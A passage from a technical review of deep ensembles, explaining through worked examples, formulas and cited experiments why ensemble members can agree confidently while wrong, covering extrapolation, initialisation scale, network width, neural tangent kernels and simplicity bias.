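The table gives this chance for five and ten independent members. The last column is for five members whose slopes have a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

| r | Five independent members | Ten independent members | Five correlated members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.2% | 33% |
| 1 | 42% | 18% | 60% |
| 2 | 89% | 79% | 92% |

When r is 0, five independent members are rarely unanimous. When the shared tendency is twice the standard deviation, they are unanimous in about nine cases out of ten, and doubling the ensemble only reduces this to about eight in ten. These figures are not measurements of real networks, whose slopes need not be Gaussian and whose r will vary from one direction to another. The split into shared and individual parts does have some theoretical support, though. In the very wide networks that Ziomek and colleagues analysed,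 a trained member's output is a prediction fixed by the data and architecture, plus a remainder that comes from its own random initial function.

Correlation makes unanimity more likely because part of the random variation then shifts every member in the same direction. At r = 0 with a correlation of 0.5, the chance of unanimity is exactly 2/(M + 1), which is 33% for five members and 18% for ten. Without correlation, it would be 6% for five members and 0.2% for ten. Members that start from the same pretrained network could plausibly be correlated. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

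Chance agreement is much rarer with more classes. If each of five independent members were equally likely to choose any of ten classes, they would all agree once in 10,000 cases. If all the members often agree when there are many classes to choose from, this therefore suggests that they share a tendency.

### Agreement without extreme inputs

The vote calculation assumes that members become certain, but they may not do so on unfamiliar images or text of ordinary size. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text data sets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisier photographs and sketches of the same objects. The predictions tended to move towards a single constant, close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss,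 this constant is the list of class frequencies in the training set. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, but not for adversarial inputs.

Kang and colleagues' finding suggests a second way for disagreement within an ensemble to vanish, although they did not study such disagreement. If all members drift to the same constant, mutual information falls to zero. With ten equally common classes this is fairly harmless, because the total entropy is at its maximum of 2.30 nats and can still flag the input. But if 99% of the training patients were healthy, the constant would be a 99% probability of "healthy", and the members would agree confidently.

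### Regression: the error can outrun the spread

In regression, differences between the members' slopes still show in their predictions. Two classifiers whose logit gaps grow with slopes of 1.8 and 2.2 both become certain of the same class, but the predictions of two regression networks with those slopes move apart by 0.4 for every unit of distance. The spread of a ReLU regression ensemble, here the square root of the ensemble variance, therefore grows with distance unless the final slopes are identical.

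The straight-line behaviour starts close to the data. Having finitely many affine pieces guarantees only that a ReLU network is eventually linear along a ray, possibly very far out. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained on squared error with tiny gradient steps. Along any direction from the origin, the difference between the network's slope at distance t and its final slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In their experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always explained more than 99% of the variance.

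Ziomek and colleagues saw similar behaviour in one-dimensional experiments, where networks without layer normalisation typically continued the local trend at the edge of the data. Consider an ensemble that has learned y = x² on the interval from −1 to 1. Suppose that all members pass through the point (1, 1) and continue in straight lines, with slopes that average 2, the true slope at x = 1, and have a standard deviation of 0.2. At a distance d beyond the edge, the ensemble's error is d² and its spread is 0.2d.

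| x | True value | Ensemble mean | Error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 121 | 21 | 100 | 2 |

The spread grows with x, as one would hope, but at x = 5 the error is 20 times the spread. A band of two standard deviations around the mean contains the true value only up to x = 1.4. If the true function had continued as a straight line with slope 2, the error at x = 5 would be zero, but the spread would still be 0.8, because it depends on how much the members' slopes vary and not on how the true function continues.

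ReLU networks that agree can therefore be right when the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their wide networks converge to the correct linear function if they have enough training examples and the data cover every direction from the origin. The networks extrapolated much worse when one feature was constant in the training data or when some features were always positive or always negative. They failed to extrapolate on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, even with suitable settings.

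Statisticians call the members' shared error bias, and the ensemble variance does not measure it. In the x² example, the average squared error of a member at x = 5 is 16² + 0.8² = 256.64. The ensemble variance captures 0.64 of this, or about 0.25%. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes the standard estimates of epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete, because measuring the bias would require knowing the true function. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly at one end, where there is almost no noise. Regularisation, which favours simpler functions, kept the members from learning the oscillations. The ensemble variance stayed low there, while the predicted noise was too high because each network's noise estimate included its own systematic error. This happened inside the training range, so members can share an error even without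 extrapolating.

The spread may still rank inputs well when its size is wrong. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, a 2026 study, used an ensemble of five networks to predict how quickly a fusion plasma becomes unstable, and applied it to a different fusion machine, SPARC. The spread increased with distance from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and prediction error on the test set rose steadily with the spread. A rank correlation does not show that the spread grows as fast as the error, but it can be enough to decide which predictions to check.

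### Activations that level off

The spread can level off if the network's activation function saturates. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the output of a tanh network tends to a constant as the input moves farther out in any given direction. The members may have different constants, and the spread of their predictions then tends to the spread of those constants. Suppose tanh members trained on the x² data have levelled off by x = 5, at values with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The spread is then 0.1 at both x = 5 and x = 10, while the error of the mean prediction rises from 23.5 to 98.5.

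Layer normalisation can have a similar effect on the spread while improving the predictions. In Ziomek and colleagues' one-dimensional experiments, the outputs of networks with a normalisation layer quickly levelled off outside the training range. The researchers also trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins and tested them on proteins larger than any in the training set. Networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variance, and those without it explained 31%. But because the outputs of normalised networks are bounded, the spread of an ensemble of them would not keep growing steadily with distance from the training data, as it otherwise does.

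*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tracked both error and spread as inputs moved away from the training data. The study's tanh networks predict the energy of carbon crystals from the positions of their atoms. The researchers built 100-member ensembles in four ways, one of which used different random starting weights. They compressed and stretched simulated crystals of diamond, graphite and graphene, and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical calculations.

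At first, the spread rose modestly as the crystals left the training range, but more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For diamond, most of the reference energies lay more than one standard deviation from the ensemble mean. The pattern appeared with all four kinds of ensemble, although graphite and graphene had to be compressed or stretched by up to 20% to show it. A small spread could therefore mean either that a crystal was close to the training data or that it was very far away.

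Kurniawan and colleagues concluded that saturation does not fully explain the fall in spread. They examined the outputs of the last hidden layer for graphene. Under extreme compression, where the spread was small, these outputs were at the limits of tanh. Under milder compression, where the spread was larger, they were more varied. But they were at the limits again near the crystal's normal size, well within the training range. The researchers also trained SchNet, a graph neural network, on the same data. Its ensemble was overconfident outside the training range too, and in some cases its spread levelled off as the crystals moved further from the data.

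## How initialisation and width set the disagreement

The vote calculation and the x² example both assumed a standard deviation for the members' slopes. For linear regression, it can be calculated exactly, and it depends on the scale of the random starting weights. Very wide networks behave almost like linear regression, so much of the result also applies to them.

### Weights that training never moves

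Suppose each member predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, f(x) = w·x, and there are more weights than training examples. Each member draws its starting weights w₀ independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀, then minimises squared error by gradient descent. The gradient for one example is the prediction error times that example's input vector. Every step therefore moves the weights along some combination of the training inputs, never in a direction perpendicular to all of them. Once the error reaches zero, the weights are

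$$w_\infty = w_{\text{fit}} + P\,w_0 .$$

Here w_fit is the smallest weight vector that fits the data, and it is the same for every member. P is the projection that keeps only the part of a vector perpendicular to every training input, so Pw₀ is what remains of the random start. The ensemble variance at a new input x is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sigma_0^2\,\lVert Px\rVert^2 ,$$

where ‖Px‖ is the distance from x to the span of the training inputs, the set of all their weighted combinations.

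Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, and the training data all lie on the first axis and determine that the first weight is 2. With σ₀ = 0.1, the input x = (1, 100) is 100 away from the span of the training data, so the members' predictions have a mean of 2 and a spread of 10. The input (100, 0) is about as far from the origin but lies in the span, so the spread there is zero.

Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, gradually removes the leftover because no gradient from the data restores it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0005, each step multiplies the leftover by 0.99995. After 100,000 steps, the leftover is e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, of its initial size, and the spread at (1, 100) is 0.07. If every member starts from zero weights, the spread is 0. The data are the same in all three cases. If the true second weight were 0.5, the correct answer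 would be 52 and the ensemble's error would be about 50 in each case. That error is five times the spread without weight decay and more than 700 times the spread with it.

The argument also covers linear classifiers, since the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also a combination of training inputs. Let w·x be the gap between the logits of two classes, and suppose training has again brought the first weight to 2. Along the ray through (1, 100), the slope of the gap has mean 2 and standard deviation 10. That gives r = 0.2 in the vote calculation, so five members end up unanimous about 8% of the time. After the weight decay above, r is about 30 and they are practically always unanimous.

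Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, compares this variance with the Bayesian answer. If the true weights come from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, the exact Bayesian variance at x is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble therefore ranks inputs correctly but misstates the variance by a factor of (σ₀/τ)², which can be arbitrarily large or small. Young trained ensembles of 256 linear models with 60 weights each on 20 examples, at initial scales spanning a factor of about 300. The measured variance matched σ₀²‖Px‖² with a median error of 1.9%, and it equalled the Bayesian variance only when σ₀ was equal to τ.

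Jain and Bates found that training randomness makes up most of their estimate of epistemic uncertainty. But the networks behind that estimate also start from random weights, so a larger initial scale could raise both the estimate and the ensemble's disagreement.

The leftover disagreement exists only because the data leave some weights undetermined. Young also trained eight-member ensembles on simulated tasks where the examples shown to the network carry no information about the answer, so the best prediction is always 50%. All members learned to predict 50%, and their mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

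### The same leftover in a wide network

A neural network is not linear in its weights. However, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that a very wide one, trained by gradient descent with a small enough learning rate, stays close to its first-order expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0) .$$

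The initial function f₀ is what the network computes before training, and ∇f₀(x) is its gradient with respect to the weights. Training then amounts to linear regression with ∇f₀(x) as the feature vector and the change in the weights as the coefficients. The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x)·∇f₀(x′), measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. As the hidden layers widen, this kernel approaches a function that is the same for every random start.

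Write X for the training inputs and y for their targets. An infinitely wide member trained to zero squared error computes

$$f_\infty(x) = q_x\,y + \bigl[f_0(x) - q_x f_0(X)\bigr], \qquad q_x = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1} .$$

The row of numbers q_x gives the influence of each training example on the prediction at x. The first term is the same for all members. The bracket is the initial function minus the correction that training makes to it. This correction cancels the initial function completely at a training input, but almost all of the initial function remains where the kernel links x only weakly to the data.

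In this limit the initial functions are draws from a Gaussian process with mean zero. If κ is its kernel, the ensemble variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f_\infty(x)] = \kappa(x,x) + q_x\,\kappa(X,X)\,q_x^{\top} - 2\,q_x\,\kappa(X,x) .$$

The linear formula is the special case in which Θ(x, x′) = x·x′ and κ = σ₀²Θ. The variance does not depend on the targets, so it cannot reflect the members' shared error.

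Distance under these kernels can differ greatly from ordinary distance. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive factor t multiplies the output by exactly t, at any width. If every member fits the target y₁ at a training input x₁, every member predicts ty₁ at tx₁, and the ensemble variance there is zero however large t is. Similarly, classifiers of this kind that agree on a training image also agree on every scaled-up copy of it, and their confidence grows with t. With bias terms, the agreement is only approximate.

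The formulas are exact only at infinite width, but Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation closely matched trained networks of finite width, including a wide residual network. Their variance formula also accurately described the variation in ensembles of finite networks. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) also traces the spread of very wide networks to the random initial function. Each member resembles the most probable function under a prior with its own mean. The theory's weak point is that networks in this regime barely change their features during training, whereas most successful networks change theirs considerably.

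### Two kinds of noise at finite width

At finite width, the kernel Θ also varies from one random start to another. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) therefore separates two sources of disagreement. Functional noise comes from the random initial function and produces the variance in the formula above. Kernel noise comes from the random gradients, which make each member generalise slightly differently from the same examples. The variance terms that involve kernel noise shrink in proportion to 1/width. *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025), a particle-physics study, measured the kernel across an ensemble of networks and found that it varied less as the layers widened.

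In a two-dimensional toy problem, the variance from functional noise tracked the input's distance from the training points, while the variance from kernel noise tracked the angle between the input and those points. Functional noise therefore looks more useful for flagging distant inputs.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by removing one source of noise at a time. To remove functional noise, they subtracted each network's initial function from its output. To remove kernel noise, they started all members from the same weights and gave each a different untrained random function in place of the shared initial function. They then trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and used the ensemble variance to detect unfamiliar images. The AUROC scores were as follows.

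| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Standard ensemble | Without functional noise | Without kernel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.988 |
| Digits | Letters | 0.930 | 0.873 | 0.943 |
| Digits | Japanese characters | 0.991 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.557 | 0.554 | 0.455 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.884 | 0.791 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (iSUN) | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.845 |

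On digits, functional noise improved detection of unfamiliar images and kernel noise worsened it. On CIFAR-10, removing either source worsened detection and also lowered test accuracy, from 63% to 57% without functional noise and to 59% without kernel noise. But in WRN-28-10, a much larger residual network, removing functional noise improved detection of most kinds of unfamiliar image, although the researchers highlighted differences at p < 0.2, a loose standard.

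There is no general rule about which noise to keep. How these networks were initialised still affected what their ensembles could detect, even though all of them had trained to a very low loss. The random order of the training examples seems to matter less. With 1,000 training examples, there was no significant difference between ensembles trained on small random batches and ensembles that used the full data set at every step.

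### Disagreement as a measure of missing width

A random-feature model is a network whose hidden layer stays at its random starting values while only the last layer trains. If the last layer starts at zero, the initial function is zero and adds nothing to the trained one, so ensemble members differ only in their random features. This isolates kernel noise. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied ensembles of these models with more features than training examples, so that every member fits the data exactly.

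Under mild assumptions about the features, the average of infinitely many such members provably equals a single model of infinite width. The ensemble variance at x is therefore the expected squared gap between one member's prediction and the infinite-width model's. It measures how much the prediction would change if the network were much wider.

This can coincide with a more familiar kind of uncertainty. If the features behave like independent Gaussian draws, the ensemble variance with D features and n training examples is

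$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = v(x)\,\frac{\lVert f_\infty\rVert^2}{D-n-1} ,$$

where v(x) is the noise-free variance of a Gaussian process and ‖f∞‖ is a measure of the size of the infinite-width function. The variance then rises and falls across inputs exactly as the GP variance does. Its overall size is another matter. With 100 training examples, going from 201 features to 1,101 cuts the ensemble variance to a tenth, if ‖f∞‖ stays the same, although the data and the GP variance have not changed. Doubling all the targets quadruples the ensemble variance and leaves the GP variance alone. If all the targets are zero, every member predicts zero everywhere.

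For other features, the ensemble variance may not even be proportional to the GP variance. A ReLU unit's values at different inputs are not independent, because its values at enough training points determine its weights, and hence its value at every other input. With 200 ReLU features and six training points, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble variance differed substantially from the GP variance across the input range. They conclude that ensemble variance generally has no standard Bayesian or frequentist interpretation. This result doesn't transfer directly to deep ensembles, because random-feature models leave out functional noise and learned features.

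There is some evidence of a similar pattern in real networks. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with single larger networks, for example four ResNet-18 image classifiers with one network four times as wide. In Dern and colleagues' summary of the results, the predictions of the ensemble and the larger network were strongly correlated input by input, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. The ensemble's variance also tracked the improvement expected from a larger network. On this reading, agreement among the members suggests that a wider network of the same kind would give a similar answer, which it might do even where the training data don't determine the answer.

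Four small networks use about as much memory as one network with four times the parameters, so the comparison matters in practice. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) proved in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* that with a fixed total number of random features, one large model has the lowest error when regularisation is tuned optimally. Ensembles come close if each member still has more features than there are training examples, and unlike a single model, they have members whose disagreement can be measured.

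### Ensembles of ensembles

If widening a network resembles averaging several networks, an ensemble of wide networks resembles an ensemble of ensembles. To examine how this affects disagreement, Kirsch divided 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into equal groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12, and treated each group's averaged prediction as one ensemble member.

As the groups grew, their mutual information on house numbers concentrated near zero, and AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images slowly fell. This happened because averaging the members within each group shrinks the differences between groups. In regression, the mean of 12 independent members has a twelfth of the variance of a single member. Members still disagree within each group, but a comparison between groups leaves that disagreement out. AUROC may also have fallen partly because two groups give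 a noisier estimate of disagreement than 24.

Kirsch then varied the width of networks with two hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, in ensembles of ten. As width increased up to 64 times the original, accuracy stayed about the same while mutual information fell on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. Detection of clothing still improved slightly. This improvement cannot be relied on, because Fellaji and Pennerath, whose experiment Kirsch was reproducing, reported that detection became significantly worse in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

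Kirsch's hypothesised explanation is that wide layers average over many units, much as an ensemble averages over members. To test it, he searched one of the widest networks for ten subnetworks with different weights that each still fitted the digits. Their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained full-width networks. This is suggestive, but the search rewarded differences between the subnetworks, so it may have created some of the diversity it found.

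### When infinitely wide members coincide

Infinitely wide members converge to the same function only in some cases, depending on how they are initialised and which layers they train. Infinite width gives every member the same neural tangent kernel, which removes kernel noise but not functional noise. Lee and colleagues' formula shows that the initial function remains in the trained network, and *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) relies on the same fact. Kirsch also connects his results to the theory of this kernel, but writes that infinitely wide members all converge to the same function, without limiting the claim to those cases.

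| Training set-up | Infinitely wide members |
|---|---|
| Random features, last layer starts at zero | Coincide |
| All layers trained, initial function subtracted | Coincide |
| Only the last layer trained, random start | Differ, with the spread of a Bayesian posterior |
| All layers trained, random start | Differ, but generally not with the spread of a Bayesian posterior |

Members also coincide if their starting weights shrink fast enough with width to send the initial outputs to zero, because κ then vanishes from the variance formula. The table assumes training without weight decay. Weight decay should gradually shrink the initial function, much as it shrank the leftover weights in linear regression.

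When all layers train, the ensemble's spread has no Bayesian interpretation because two different kernels are involved. The kernel κ describes how the initial function varies, while Θ, which also includes contributions from the earlier layers, determines how corrections at the training points change predictions elsewhere. He et al. proved that the spread of a standard ensemble is never larger than that of the Bayesian posterior with prior kernel Θ. They recover this posterior by adding an untrained random function to each member.

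The difference can be large. Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases is trained on a single input, then evaluated at a new input of the same length, 60° from the first. If the initial function has a variance of 1 at the new input, the formulas give a variance of 0.63 when only the last layer trains and 0.65 when both layers do. The posterior with kernel Θ has a variance of 1.56. All three would be zero if the new input pointed in the same direction as the training input, whatever its length.

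This suggests that as real networks grow, kernel noise should fade and disagreement should level off at the amount functional noise produces. Kirsch's digit experiment is consistent with this prediction, but also with the averaging hypothesis.

Language models provide data over a much wider range of sizes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement between models of equal or similar size on recent web text. Disagreement fell in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ was between 0.08 and 0.20, so a model with ten times as many parameters has 17% to 37% less disagreement. Fading kernel noise alone would suggest a faster decline, because a variance proportional to 1/width falls by about 68% when a network of fixed depth is widened to have ten times as many parameters. But larger language models are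 also deeper and trained on more data, so the comparison is rough.

The members' shared error fell by an estimated 32% to 53% for each tenfold increase in model size, faster than their disagreement did. Disagreement therefore makes up a larger share of the total error in larger models, at least on this kind of text. The members of one model family disagreed more on specialised material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, than on web text, but this disagreement also fell with size.

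Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also created some ensembles by training one model part of the way and then continuing the training several times with the data in different orders. The later the copies separated, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed another power law. This is a concern for ensembles made by fine-tuning a single pretrained network, because their members all inherit what remains of the same random initialisation, which therefore contributes nothing to their disagreement.

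## Members that rely on the same simple feature

Ensemble members can also agree through learning new features, a process that the theory of very wide networks leaves out. If every member learns to rely on the same feature of the input, their predictions depend only on that feature, whatever their starting weights were. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, a tendency called simplicity bias.

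### Counting linear pieces

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined simplicity precisely in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. A feature in their data is one coordinate of the input, or one block of an image. Its complexity is the fewest linear pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. If positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, one piece is enough, and the feature is linear. In a k-slab feature, the two classes alternate in k separate bands along a line, so the classifier needs k − 1 pieces, or four for a 5-slab feature.

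The first dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 5-slab coordinates, and each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly on its own. A second has one 5-slab coordinate and 49 7-slab coordinates. In a third, each image has a handwritten digit stacked above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class always show the digit 0 with a car, and images in the other always show the digit 1 with a truck. Nobody has counted linear pieces for these images, but the digits are clearly easier to tell apart than the vehicles.

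To find out which features a trained network uses, the researchers scrambled some of them in the test data, replacing their values in each example with those from another example drawn at random. The scrambled features still have realistic values but no longer carry any information about the label. If scrambling a feature changes nothing, the network was not using it. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC), where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance when the classes are equally common.

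| Data | Networks | AUC, simple feature scrambled | AUC, all complex features scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and 5-slabs | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab and 7-slabs | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and vehicle | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The result was the same with 249 complex features and a single simple one. Scrambling the complex features left even the logits almost unchanged. The networks could learn these features, since they reached 100% accuracy on the slabs once the researchers removed the linear coordinate. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the vehicles alone.

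Changing the optimiser, the activation function, dropout or weight decay made no difference. Neither did multiplying the starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10, although in linear regression the ensemble's spread is proportional to the scale of the starting weights. Starting the networks from weights already trained on slab features did help, and these networks kept some of their reliance on the slabs.

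### Why gradient descent favours the linear coordinate

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simpler dataset with labels y = ±1. The first coordinate equals y. The second is a 3-slab: it is 0 when y = −1, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when y = 1. The other d − 2 coordinates are pure noise. The network is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x), \qquad v_j=\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

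Only the weights wⱼ train, from small random values. Their Theorem 1 states that after a number of steps that does not grow with d, the test error is close to zero and, with high probability,

$$|w_{1j}|\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}|=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

Here w₁ⱼ is hidden unit j's weight on the linear coordinate and w₂ⱼ is its weight on the slab. The ratio between them grows at least as fast as √d.

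The proof compares the gradients of unit j's two weights, w₁ⱼ on the linear coordinate and w₂ⱼ on the slab coordinate. The training loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), so each example contributes to the gradient until y·f(x) reaches 1. Every example that switches unit j on pushes w₁ⱼ towards the sign of vⱼ. About half of the examples switch it on, so each step of size η adds about ηvⱼ/2, and w₁ⱼ reaches 2vⱼ after roughly 4/η steps. Only positive examples push the slab weight. Those with slab values of +1 and −1 push it in opposite directions, and the pushes nearly cancel as long as w₂ⱼ is small. The slab weight has therefore barely moved by the time the linear coordinate fits the labels.

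If half of the vⱼ are positive and half negative, adding up the units gives f(x) ≈ x₁. The random start affects only terms that vanish as d grows, so separately trained networks compute almost the same function. However, the proof applies only when d is astronomically large, and the evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from the experiments. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to a much broader class of data, in which the features are independent given the label and only one is linearly separable. Under some technical conditions, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer depends on that feature alone if its training converges.

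### What an ensemble adds

Shah and colleagues also trained ensembles on so few examples that single networks overfitted. When all the features were 5-slabs, and so equally simple, different random starts led members to rely on different coordinates. Single networks were about 75% accurate. Ensembles of five improved on this by about 15%, and ensembles of ten by about 20%.

The other dataset combined noise-free 7-slabs with a linear coordinate that carried no information about the label in half of the examples. A classifier that uses only the linear coordinate can be at most 75% accurate, while one that uses the slabs can reach 100%. Every member relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten members stayed at 75%. Random starts led members to different features when those features were equally simple, but did not lead any member to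 a more complex one.

Members that rely only on the digit agree on a stacked image of a zero and a truck, even though the training data do not determine its class. Zeros came only with cars in training, and trucks only with ones, so either half of the image could decide the class. An ideal ensemble would be undecided. But these members' logits are about the same as for a zero with a car, a combination that appears in the training data, so every member is nearly certain of the first class.

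In a small model of the alternatives, a member's logit gap is a·s + b·c, where s is 1 for a zero and −1 for a one, c is 1 for a car and −1 for a truck, and a + b = 5. On every training image, the gap is 5 in favour of the correct class, which gives a confidence of 0.993. On a zero with a truck, the gap is a − b.

| Features that five members use | Members' probabilities for the first class | Total entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
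|---|---|---|---|
| All use the digit | 0.993 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Three use the digit, two the vehicle | 0.993 (three), 0.007 (two) | 0.674 | 0.63 |
| All use both equally | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |

The three ensembles give identical outputs on all images like those in the training set, so neither the training loss nor ordinary test accuracy can distinguish them. If the correct label depends on the vehicle, the first ensemble is confidently wrong on every zero with a truck, and neither total entropy nor mutual information indicates the error.

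The experiments support the first row. Scrambling the photographs paired about half of the digits with the wrong vehicle but hardly changed the logits. Shah and colleagues measured the ensembles' accuracy rather than their mutual information, but an ensemble whose members are all nearly certain of the same class can have only a little mutual information. The replacement photographs were always cars or trucks, so the test covers only new combinations of familiar parts and does not establish how these networks would respond to a zero paired with a frog.

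### Separately trained networks do differ

The designed datasets have one feature that is much simpler than the rest and predicts the label about as well, but ordinary data may not have such a feature. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that several earlier measures of simplicity bias depend on carefully controlled datasets.

The main opposing evidence comes from *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019), which proposed the explanation that separate seeds reach separate low-loss regions. The researchers trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and counted how often two networks predicted different classes. Networks trained from different random starts disagreed far more often than networks taken from a single training run or sampled from the weights around one solution.

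They also calculated how much disagreement to expect if errors were independent. With C classes and two networks of accuracy a, the expected share of differing predictions is

$$2a(1-a)+(1-a)^2\,\frac{C-2}{C-1} .$$

For ten classes and 90% accuracy, this is 18.9%. Real pairs stayed below the limit, so their errors were partly shared.

Members still differed on unfamiliar images. On house numbers, CIFAR-10 networks trained from separate starts had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.384, compared with 0.153 for networks from a single run. The paper's text describes this divergence as an average over the members, which would make it the same as mutual information. The printed formula is a sum, which would make the mutual information about 0.08 nats for five members. Both values are well below the five-member maximum of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, so the members agreed a good deal on either reading.

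These findings are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues. Natural photographs probably contain many similarly simple features, such as colours and textures, and the 5-slab experiment suggests that members will then rely on different ones. Fort and colleagues show that members differ on average, but there can still be many inputs on which one simple feature dominates and all the members rely on it.

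*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) gives further evidence that members learn partly different features. In image experiments, a linear classifier did much better on unfamiliar data when it used the combined features of several independently trained networks than when it used those of one larger network. But that classifier used labelled examples to learn which features mattered, whereas an ordinary ensemble just averages its members' predictions.

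Networks built on the same pretrained features can be far more alike. Morwani and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer on the 2,048 output features of a frozen ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet. For a two-class version of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, a single direction in this feature space nearly determined the prediction. Accuracy fell from 93% to 50% when the researchers swapped the features' component along that direction between images, but only to 90% when they swapped everything else. New networks trained without the direction were still highly accurate, so the other features were informative too.

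When two of these small networks were trained independently, their logits within each class had a correlation of more than 99% on Imagenette, its two-class version and Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. The less accurate network also made 93% to 97% of the more accurate network's mistakes. The members of an ensemble fine-tuned with a shared frozen feature extractor may therefore disagree very little, even on data not designed to produce this result.

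More training data weakens simplicity bias only in some cases. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which means minimizing the length of a description of the classifier plus the length of whatever else is needed to recover the labels. A complex feature reduces this total only if it shortens the second part by more than it lengthens the first. As the theory predicts, networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features when trained on more data.

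Suppose a simple feature leaves 10% of 40,000 labels undetermined. Specifying those labels takes one bit each, so a complex feature that determines every label gives a shorter total description if it takes fewer than 4,000 extra bits to describe. With ten times the data, the limit rises to 40,000 bits. Shah and colleagues tested networks on 40,000 examples of similar data, with a noisy linear coordinate and a 7-slab coordinate that determined every label. The networks still used only the linear coordinate and stayed at about 95% accuracy, even after a search over 180 training settings.

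If the simple feature already predicts every training label, the complex one can't improve training accuracy, and more data of the same kind won't change that. This is true of the stacked images, where members could be kept from all relying on the digit only by adding examples in which the digit and the vehicle indicate different labels, or by using a training method that pushes members toward different features.

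### Other architectures and other developers

Building the ensemble from different kinds of network would not have solved the problem on the stacked images, because all four architectures used the digit. Shah and colleagues also found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on the slab data were vulnerable to essentially the same small perturbation, so it could change all of their predictions together.

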